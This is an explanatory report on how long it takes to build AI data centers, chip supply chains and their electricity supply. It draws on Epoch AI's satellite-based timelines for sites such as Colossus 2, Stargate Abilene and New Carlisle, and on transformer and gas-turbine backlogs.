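# How long it takes to build AI data centers and chip fabs, and how far the delays limit a state's AI build-up

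## What has to be built before a state can train or run frontier AI?

Compute, the physical base of artificial intelligence, consists of chips, the data centers that house them, and the electricity that runs them. AI companies use it mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model, and frontier training, which produces one of the most capable models in existence, occupies a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to do work, and mass inference means running very many copies at once. Both use the same chips, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, so a chip that is serving customers is unavailable for training the next model.

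Most countries have little compute, and a country that wants a lot of it has to wait for chips, buildings to house them, and electricity. Before the chips can be made, the factories and the machines inside them must be built. Each of these steps has a lead time, which is the time from a stated start, such as a decision or an order, to a stated finish, such as delivery or first operation.

### From lithography machine to working cluster

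The supply chain starts with machines that print patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

The machines go into a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. The fabs that matter most here belong to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which controls about 90% of the world's advanced chipmaking, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. TSMC makes the AI processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend processors come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain that developed after US export controls cut the company off from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Huawei accounted for roughly 6%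 of AI chips in 2025.

A fab makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor, supplies them with data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS that lays the parts side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections.

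The scarcest of these links keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became scarce instead, a shortage Epoch expects to last through 2027. In 2024 and 2025, the four big US chip designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, because phones and PCs took most of them. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. That gets harder as the next generation of AI chips moves to a newer process and takes a larger share, so a government that fixed its memory shortage in 2026 might well be short of wafers a year or two later.

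Finished AI chips go into servers with ordinary processors and networking parts, and the servers go into racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. All of that power becomes heat, so the building needs liquid cooling, with pipes running to metal plates on the chips and large chillers or cooling towers outside. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build many of their own sites, and specialist developers build others. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

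Electricity comes from the public grid, from power plants beside the data center (on-site generation), or from both. The plan for Abilene was to start with on-site gas turbines and get a larger grid connection later. Finding enough power is much harder in some countries than in others. Epoch expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generation and 2.5% of China's, but roughly a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

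The last step is the fit-out, when crews install power, cooling, racks and networks inside the finished shell. When Epoch AI estimates a site's opening date from satellite images, it assumes by default that the first chips start running 150 days after the roof is finished. Until the fit-out is done, the owner does not have a cluster, meaning thousands of chips wired together closely enough to work on a single job.

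### How large the largest sites are

An H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's H100-equivalents by adding up the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that all its chips can perform and dividing by the H100's own rate, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers. In June 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, could perform at most about 2.20 × 10²¹ of these operations per second, or 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

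IT power is the electricity the computers can draw. The whole facility needs roughly 20–50% more, for cooling and losses. Announcements often give one of these figures without specifying which, so a "1 gigawatt" site may have anywhere from about 670 to 1,000 megawatts for its computers.

By late 2026 Colossus 2 had grown again and led on both measures. Epoch AI lists these as the five largest AI data centers by IT power:

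| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon mostly installs its own Trainium processors, which deliver less computation per megawatt than Abilene's chips. For comparison, the leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch estimates that the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 4 model was about the same size.

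These estimates are fairly rough. Where Epoch does not know the number of chips, it counts the fans and chillers in satellite images and infers the IT power from them. It estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2. The figures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that. A site's compute also does not all have to go into one training run. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

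Training a frontier model is a single job, so it needs a great many chips with very fast links between them, usually at one site. Inference splits into many separate jobs that smaller, scattered sites can handle, and its speed depends heavily on how much memory each chip has and how fast the chip can read it.

H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they are a better guide to training than to inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how the memory needed for a given amount of arithmetic varies widely with the task, such as chatting or operating a computer. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute, counted in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold.

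### Fielded and latent capacity

Fielded capacity is the AI chips that a state has installed and powered and can use today. Latent capacity is the money, industry, skills, land and power that it could turn into AI compute but has not yet.

Suppose that state A runs a million H100-equivalents and state B runs 100,000. B also has $50 billion to spend, a good construction industry, and 1.5 gigawatts of power station output that nobody is using. At the ratios of Colossus 2, that much electricity could run over a million more H100-equivalents, and at Epoch's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, B can afford them. On fielded capacity A is ten times stronger. Whether that lead is worth much depends on how long B needs to get the chips and switch them on. If it takes B a year, A has a year's head start. If nobody will sell B the chips, the money and the power stations do very little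 for it. (Chips that sit in a warehouse waiting for electricity are latent too, which is a real possibility where the grid is full.)

Some states have the expertise and plants to build a nuclear bomb quickly but have chosen not to. With AI, nearly everyone with this kind of latent capacity is trying to use it.

Comparisons of the United States and China often confuse fielded capacity with latent capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) credited the United States with roughly ten times China's compute and concluded that the United States could put proportionally more "AI employees" to work across its economy, which is a claim about fielded capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* reports that the United States leads in data center energy capacity, but that China's energy base and central planning may leave it better placed to scale in the long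 term. This is compatible with RAND's claim because it concerns latent capacity, and only the electrical part of it. China's chip problem is visible at Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The distinction matters most when rivals estimate how much time they have. Gan models an agreement between two leading AI powers to pause frontier development, in which each side needs enough warning to respond if the other secretly continues. In the model's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months. A real state might manage that or fall far short of it,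 and a rival that counted only the chips running today could badly misjudge its warning time in either direction.

### When the clock starts and stops

A lead time means little unless its start and end points are stated. In a hypothetical project, a government decides in January 2027 to build a data center campus. Design, land and permits take two and a half years, and builders break ground in July 2029. The chips, ordered in July 2028, are ready when the first hall is. The first hall starts operating in November 2029, and the last reaches full capacity in January 2031.

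This project took four months from groundbreaking to first operation, 16 months from the chip order to first operation, and four years from the decision to full capacity. A planning ministry should use the four-year figure, though a company that wants to impress investors will quote the four months.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing at the data center was under way at the end of February 2025 and that a first cluster was running by mid-October, less than eight months later. The site reached an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026, after 15 and a half months, and Epoch projects the third building for February 2027, two years after the clearing. Even the two-year figure excludes any time spent planning the site and putting up the building that already stood next to the cleared land.

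Epoch measures build time from visible land clearing because satellite images don't show when a company decided to build or placed its orders. The end point is also unclear, since some companies call a site operational when it begins to draw power and others wait until the first compute cluster is online.

Researchers' estimates have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* measures from the planning of a project to the deployment of the resulting model, and notes in a footnote that this is hard to pin down. For a fab, the essay starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it and stops somewhere between the first chips and full production. Between those two endpoints is the ramp, when output rises along with yield, the share of chips that work. Permits can add just as much time at the start. The essay cites an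 average of around 4.5 years for US federal environmental reviews between 2010 and 2018, which an estimate that starts at groundbreaking leaves out.

### Why the delays do not simply add up

Some steps can run at the same time, and others have to wait for earlier ones to finish. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish.

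Suppose a data center needs a building, which takes 12 months to construct, and chips, which take 9 months to arrive. The owner can order the chips on the day construction starts. Installing and testing them takes another 4 months and cannot begin until both the building and the chips are ready. The project takes 16 months rather than the 25 you get by adding the three steps, because the chips arrive while the building is still under construction.

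The critical path here runs through construction and installation. Paying extra to get the chips 3 months sooner would not shorten the project, because they would have to wait for the building. Speeding up construction helps only until the chips become the bottleneck. Cutting construction from 12 months to 6 shortens the project by only 3 months, from 16 to 13, because the chips still take 9 months to arrive.

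Real projects have many more steps, and it is often unclear which of them can overlap. A large campus is made up of separate buildings, so the first can run chips while work continues on several others. But Epoch's essay on lead times notes that a developer may prefer to learn from the first building before committing to the rest, in which case the later buildings have to wait.

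## How long have the largest AI data centers taken to build?

The record-size AI data centers took between just under four months and three and a half years to go from the first visible work on site to the first running chips. The two fastest builds started with an existing building, while two campuses on bare land took about 16 months each. Most of the dates behind these figures come from Epoch AI, which has to infer them from outside the sites.

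### How Epoch AI dates a construction site

The start date is the easiest to establish. Free low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and show when crews clear the land and when a building gets its roof. Epoch AI sometimes relies on a local permit instead. It then looks for two later dates, when any part of the site first operates and when the whole facility can draw 1 gigawatt.

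It is much harder to see when a data center first starts operating, because chips starting up inside a building change very little outside it. If no company announces the date, Epoch assumes a default of 150 days after the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Sharper images help, but there are few of them (five each for Abilene and Colossus 2). Analysts check them for chillers, generators, construction equipment and parked cars. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes two buildings that looked complete in March 2026. Epoch judged that they were not yet fully running, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two buildings already in use.

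A date in one of Epoch AI's timelines may be an observation, a company's statement or an extrapolation. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings of the Indiana campus began operating on 23 June 2025, because their roofs had been on for more than five months. The head of Amazon's cloud business first confirmed that the site was operating on 17 October, when he said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running there. The first phase took 16 months if the June date is right. Going by the interview alone, it took at most 20 months.

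Two of Epoch AI's estimates counted data center capacity as operational too early. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four Abilene buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is two buildings. The error was larger at Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center from 28 May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Its newer page, *Meta Prometheus*, gives 419,000 for that month. Several buildings there looked finished from above but were not running. On 31 August, an infrared drone video showed which buildings in one group of six were running, since the roof vents were hot on four and cold on the other two.

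The 150-day default from roof to start-up looks short for sites of this size. At New Carlisle, one building had its roof by 10 May 2025, and Epoch estimates it was running on 23 December, 227 days later. Another took at least 178 days. At Abilene, the fourth building had its roof by late September 2025 and started up around 23 May 2026, about 239 days later. These start-up dates are estimates, so they are weak evidence, but Epoch set them all later than the default would because it could see unfinished equipment.

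The power figures have proved more accurate. Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model against another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value, though Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data. The estimates can still be far off when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once mistook the dry condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

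Outsiders can check only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but gives little detail on how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that does similar tracking, sells its model to clients. Epoch also lists a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks likely, so its sample leans toward projects that succeed and omits any campus that never got past its permits.

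### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and described the build in its prospectus for investors. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company brought a first cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips online in 122 days, using the shell of an existing factory.

The company's count of 122 days is about right. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux plant. The first 35 megawatts of IT power were running by 11 August. The full first cluster, at 139 megawatts, was running by 2 September, 131 days after the road appeared.

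The count starts when work on the site starts, so it leaves out the time xAI spent finding the factory, arranging power and getting a place in Nvidia's queue. Since xAI dates only from 2023, these steps can't have taken many years, but the prospectus gives no dates for them. The count also leaves out the construction of the factory, which already existed. SemiAnalysis has described the cluster as built from scratch in 122 days, but that is true only of the computers.

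The count also stops at the first cluster, which had about 40% of the IT power that Colossus 1 eventually had. The site reached 200,000 chips in February 2025, five and a half months after the first cluster was complete, and 340 megawatts in July, 15 months after the road. Work continued that autumn, when xAI was replacing the chillers with cooling towers and adding a third substation, and Epoch's estimate of usable power fell to 268 megawatts for several weeks.

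### Colossus 2

xAI again bought a building for its second Memphis site. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis report (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), dates the project from 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse and 100 acres next to it. Epoch dates the start a week earlier, when land clearing was first visible.

By 22 August, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 site, enough for roughly 200 megawatts. On that basis it reported that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene. But the cluster was not yet running. On 8 September the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were still not fully connected, and Epoch AI dates the first 239 megawatts to 19 October. If the build time is counted until chips were running, Colossus 2 took 7.7 months to reach its first 239 megawatts and Abilene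 took 18.8 months to reach its first 206, so xAI was still about two and a half times as fast.

SpaceX's prospectus gives a figure of 91 days for that first cluster, but work was visible for 233 days. The prospectus doesn't give the day on which the count starts. If it ended on Epoch's date, it began around 20 July, by which time Musk had already shown some racks in place. The 91 days therefore probably measure the installation of computers in a nearly ready building, not the construction time. This suggests that about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors can be installed and started up within three months.

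SpaceX says the second cluster, another 220 megawatts, took 64 days. Epoch lists it as running by 6 April 2026, almost six months after the first. Epoch had previously checked the site on 13 January, when the new cooling equipment was almost complete, so the cluster could have started at any time between those dates.

Epoch's figure of 946 megawatts for 15 June 2026 is based mainly on SpaceX's prospectus, which gives 210 and 220 megawatts for the first two clusters and at least 400 for a planned third phase. Epoch multiplies the total of 830 megawatts of server power by 1.14 to cover the other equipment in the computer halls, which gives 946. The 239 megawatts for October 2025 is likewise 210 times 1.14. Epoch checked the 2026 figure against satellite images, which showed enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generation for about 900, and concluded that the third phase had started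 on time. The date is therefore an inference from equipment on the ground, and two weeks earlier SpaceX was still describing the expansion as something it expected.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 reached the newer total of 1,246 megawatts about 21 months after land clearing.

### Abilene, New Carlisle and the slower sites

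Crusoe started building on empty land at Abilene on 31 May 2024. The first of eight identical buildings was running by 26 September 2025, and Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live. The second building was running by around 24 December. Epoch estimates that the third and fourth started running in May 2026. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch takes this to mean that the chips in those buildings were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings.

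The last two buildings have no such confirmation. Epoch's date for them is 1 November 2026, because in March 2026 building eight looked about as far along as building three had in September 2025, and Epoch then had building three starting seven months after that September, in April. Epoch has since moved building three's start to late May, which makes the gap eight months, so the same reasoning would now give mid-November.

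Abilene also had a head start that its build time doesn't include. A 200-megawatt substation had been there since 2022. After an expansion in 2024, it could power the first two buildings well before the campus's own 1-gigawatt substation was ready.

New Carlisle has a similar record. Amazon cleared the first land on 9 February 2024 and had about 398 megawatts running by June 2025, 626 by December and 910 by March 2026. Epoch used a rule of thumb to date the latest step, to 1,037 megawatts on 19 October 2026. It added five months to the estimated completion date of two roofs, then four more because the cooling units beside the buildings were still incomplete.

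Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, is also one of the five largest sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing there to April 2023 and first operation to 14 October 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) also reports an October start. At Prometheus, another of the five, land was first cleared in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

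In the table, "est." marks dates that Epoch inferred without a company statement or outside report to confirm them. All power figures are IT power, and months are counted from the start of visible work.

| Site | Work starts | First operation | Months | Latest capacity | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024, existing factory | Aug 2024 (est.), 35 MW | 3.6 | Jul 2025, 340 MW | 15 |
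| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025, existing warehouse | Oct 2025, 239 MW | 7.7 | Late 2026 (est.), 1,246 MW | about 21 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sep 2025, 103 MW | 15.9 | Nov 2026 (est.), 824 MW | 29 |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 (est.), 398 MW | 16.4 | Oct 2026 (est.), 1,037 MW | 32 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025, 321 MW | 30 | Jun 2026 (est.), 636 MW | 38 |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 (est.), 76 MW | 42 | Nov 2026 (est.), 676 MW | 55 |

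The times to first operation differ by a factor of more than ten, but the sites grew at much more similar rates afterwards. Most of xAI's advantage therefore came from starting operation sooner. Between first operation and their latest capacity, the five biggest sites each added about 40 to 75 megawatts a month, with Colossus 2 the fastest and Atlanta and New Carlisle the slowest.

I would not read much into the 30 months at Atlanta and the 42 months at Prometheus. Both sites broke ground in 2022 or 2023, before the rush for AI compute was fully under way, and probably didn't begin as urgent efforts to build AI clusters. Prometheus also combines ordinary data center halls, space in other companies' buildings, and large weatherproof tents that Meta added later, so it isn't a single project.

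The 16 months at Abilene and New Carlisle are more informative, since two different builders independently achieved that time on bare land. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center on an empty site. Other Stargate campuses are on a schedule close to Abilene's. In Shackelford County, Texas, construction began in the third quarter of 2025, and the developer, Vantage, has promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, though the chips won't be running by then.

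### How the forecasts did

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt in 2026 and gave a month for each. These forecasts are a fairly good test because they were specific and the predicted dates were only two to eight months away.

The forecasts concern total facility power, but the site timelines give IT power, so the timeline figures have to be converted. Epoch usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, which run efficient sites, and by 1.4 for others. A site therefore reaches 1 gigawatt of facility power at between 714 and 833 megawatts of IT power. A better figure is available for Abilene, 147 megawatts of facility power per building, which puts the site above 1 gigawatt with its seventh building. The table uses 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2, and gives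 both results where the right multiplier is unclear.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power since then | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW in December 2025, 1,092 MW in March 2026 | About March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 686 MW in April 2026, 1,324 MW in June | Between April and June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 763–890 MW since June 2026 | No, and Epoch projects no further growth |
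| Prometheus | May 2026 | 811–946 MW at the end of November 2026 | Expected between January and July 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 882 MW in September 2026, 1,176 MW in November | About November 2026 |

None of the five data centers was early. New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 two to four months, and Abilene about four. Prometheus will be at least eight months late, mostly because tents were finished before their gas plants. After each forecast, the remaining work took roughly 1.4 to 3 times as long as Epoch expected. The sample is small, and Epoch both made the forecasts and measured the outcomes. Still, planners should probably allow a year for work forecast to take six months.

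The Atlanta site fell short in a different way. It had only about 385 to 449 megawatts of facility power in March 2026, and it was still short when the last two buildings opened in June. Microsoft may have built less than Epoch expected, or Epoch may have overestimated the plan. New building shells are under construction at the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

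Epoch predicted the order more accurately than the dates. It correctly predicted that New Carlisle would reach 1 gigawatt first and Colossus 2 second. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis had ranked New Carlisle fourth.

Company claims were less accurate. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale cluster. Epoch replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run its 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, and moved its forecast for reaching a gigawatt to May (3DTested, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 2026). In June SpaceX claimed about 1 gigawatt of compute power for the two Colossus sites combined.

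Forecast completion dates for large campuses slip by more than forecast opening dates. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April 2026, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later than first forecast.

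### What made the fast builds fast, and who could copy it

Reusing an existing warehouse is the most obvious way xAI saved time at Colossus 2, which took about eight months less to reach first operation than the campuses built on bare land. The warehouse saved at most that much, because xAI was quick in other ways too. A government with idle factories could do the same, but the factories would have to be very large, with room outside for cooling and power equipment, and the supply of such buildings is limited. xAI itself is now doing new construction at Colossus 2, where the third building had only half a roof in June 2026.

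A builder without an old factory to convert can use tents, as Meta did at Prometheus. One group of tents there went from land clearing to finished roofs in under eight months, compared with up to about 11 months for the first buildings at New Carlisle. A tent therefore saves a few months, and other builders could easily copy the approach.

Air-cooled chillers saved time at both Colossus sites. They are self-contained machines that stand in rows outside the building and blow heat into the air, and a builder can order them from a manufacturer and keep adding more. Larger cooling systems take longer. At Colossus 2, xAI began adding the first big array of dry coolers after October 2025, and according to Epoch it was complete and in use only in April 2026. By then the chillers had been cooling the first cluster for months. At Colossus 1 the chillers were temporary, and xAI had disconnected or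 removed all of them by February 2026. Another builder could easily copy this approach if it accepted a higher electricity bill, since cooling with air generally takes more power than evaporating water, and was willing to pay for a second cooling system later.

xAI also avoided a long wait for the grid by running both sites almost entirely on its own turbines and batteries at first, an approach that many other companies have since taken up, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

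Overlapping the stages of construction saves time, in principle at no extra cost. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks to the first building in June 2025, although the interior work was not due to finish until September. Epoch allows about three months to install and start the building's 50,000 chips, so waiting for the interior would have delayed its opening by months. The risk is that if the cooling is late, expensive chips sit idle in a half-finished building and lose value. A company racing its competitors will take that risk, and a government in an emergency presumably would too. A ministry that has to finish and audit one contract before it signs the next will find overlapping the work much harder.

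Early ordering is the technique with the least public evidence, since companies rarely publish order dates. But xAI had 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1 four months after work began, so it must have secured them beforehand or Nvidia must have moved it up the queue. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that xAI already had its allocation of chips for Colossus 2 but still had to raise the money to pay for them. Early ordering is the hardest advantage for a latecomer to copy, because a seller has to be willing to promise scarce chips to a buyer whose building isn't ready.

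By contrast, anyone with enough land and crews can build in phases. This doesn't shorten the time each building takes. Epoch's dates for Abilene imply that the first building took about 16 months from land clearing, and that the third and fourth took about the same. Building eight of these one after another would have taken more than ten years. Crusoe overlapped them, so the whole campus took 29 months and OpenAI could use an eighth of it after 16.

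The benefit depends on what the owner wants the chips for. One building at Abilene holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the largest clusters of mid-2024. That is plenty for serving customers but small for frontier training in late 2026. A developer who wants the whole campus for a single run has to wait for most of the buildings.

In Epoch's projections, experience on a site doesn't seem to shorten the next phase much either. Amazon's next 14 buildings at New Carlisle had visible foundations in May 2026. Epoch expects them to be running in March 2028, because the first 16 buildings took a year and ten months to go from visible foundations to operation.

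## How long does it take to get electricity to a new AI data center?

Two gas plants beside record-size AI data centers took a little over a year each to build. Anyone joining the main queues for equipment now has to wait much longer. Large transformers take about two and a half years on average from order to delivery, and a company that ordered a large gas turbine in mid-2026 is unlikely to get electricity from it before 2032. The fastest builders avoided these waits by using smaller turbines and existing grid connections, and by ordering early.

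### The grid connection and its transformers

A developer who wants grid power for a large site applies to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, the utility has to upgrade them. The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from long-distance lines to a level the buildings can use. The last step is energizing, when the utility switches the connection on.

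Transformers can hold up the substation for years. In a survey of orders by utilities and developers, the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the largest ones, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The four years in the title is PwC analysts' figure for the longest wait for the highest-capacity units.

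Transformer makers can't expand production quickly. A large transformer needs custom engineering, a special electrical steel that only a few mills produce, and months of testing before it ships. A new transformer factory takes years to build. Imports help a little. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova, the power equipment company that General Electric spun off in 2024, took $800 million of US transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill.

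The average wait for a transformer is 128 weeks, or about 29 months, which is as long as Crusoe needed for the whole Abilene campus. With that wait, transformers ordered on the day Crusoe broke ground would have arrived at about the time the last building opened. Crusoe could start earlier because the site already had a substation.

Developers can save time by ordering transformers before the utility finishes its study, at the risk of buying the wrong ones. If the study takes six months, a developer who waits for it to end before ordering will wait almost three years from application to delivery, and crews must then install and test the equipment.

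### The queue for large gas turbines

A power plant beside the data center avoids the grid study but needs generators, and most of the large projects use gas turbines. Press reports in the summer of 2026 gave 2031 as the delivery date for a new GE Vernova turbine. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for that year.

The figure comes from an earnings call on 22 July, but the company's statement there was slightly less definite. GE Vernova (2026) expected to end the year "mostly sold out" through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production slots also taken. A few 2030 slots may therefore still have been open in July.

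These are shipping dates. Chief executive Scott Strazik said that a large turbine can take another 18 months to commission on site, and that machines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would enter service in 2032 and 2033. If the company's forecast holds, a customer who signed in mid-2026 would wait roughly six or seven years for electricity.

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract. It planned to produce at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of that year, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output in 2029 falls between the last two figures, its factories will make 108 to 114 gigawatts by the end of 2030, slightly less than it already had under contract.

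About 63 of the 116 gigawatts under contract are slot reservations rather than firm orders. A customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule before placing an order, and if some of these customers drop out, others could move up. About 80% of the capacity under contract is for traditional customers and 20% is for data centers.

The other big manufacturers have large backlogs too. Jaffe (2026) reports 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy, after 15 gigawatts of orders in a single quarter, and 35 gigawatts of large turbines at Mitsubishi. Converting these backlogs into waiting times would require each company's yearly output. They also may not be directly comparable with GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, which falls to 53 without reservations.

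Demand for gas turbines was still rising fast in the summer. Customers ordered 38 gigawatts in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, according to the German article *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). By November, orders seemed to have slowed somewhat, judging by the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. But the queue shrinks only if orders fall below production. GE Vernova signed 20 gigawatts of orders and reservations in the second quarter and makes about 5 gigawatts a quarter, so new orders and reservations would have to fall by more than 75% before its queue began to shrink.

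The oil company Chevron joined the queue earlier. In June 2026 it announced that it would build a gas plant near Pecos, Texas, to supply a Microsoft data center for twenty years. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron had ordered the plant's seven large turbines about two years earlier, before it had a customer, final board approval or a settled design. Chevron expects the 2.67-gigawatt plant to start producing power in 2028, about four years after the order. On GE Vernova's forecast, a company that ordered two years after Chevron would get its electricity four or five years after Chevron does.

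### Smaller turbines and other ways round the queue

Builders in a hurry often buy aeroderivatives, gas turbines adapted from jet engines. They are much smaller than power station turbines and quicker to install. Strazik said that commissioning one could take six months, and that some customers run aeroderivatives until their large turbines arrive.

Crusoe did something similar at Abilene. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and began clearing land for turbines the same month. By January 2026, 13 months later, it had finished 360 megawatts of generation from five of those machines and several Caterpillar gas turbines. Crusoe ordered 19 more aeroderivatives in June 2025. Together the 29 machines total nearly 1 gigawatt, though the company has not said that all of them are for Abilene.

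The first building at Abilene opened in September 2025, four months before the plant was complete, and the old substation was large enough to power the building. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is ready.

A buyer today may not get small turbines as quickly as Crusoe did. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for about four times as many turbines as it shipped. It took orders for 61 small aeroderivative turbines and shipped 16, and it took orders for 52 large turbines and shipped 13.

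A site can also avoid the turbine makers' queues by using second-hand generators or reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine burns petrol. Each unit is small, so a large campus needs many of them. Batteries can cover a short interruption or a sudden jump in demand, but they only store electricity, so the site still needs a power source to charge them.

The table compares the lead times. Only the time for Abilene's plant was measured, and the dates for large turbines are company forecasts.

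| Equipment | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Order | Delivery | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie survey |
| Largest transformers | Order | Delivery | 144 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie survey |
| Large GE Vernova turbine | Contract, mid-2026 | In service, 2032–33 | About 6–7 years | Company forecast |
| Chevron's seven large turbines | Order, about mid-2024 | First power, 2028 | About 4 years | Company forecast |
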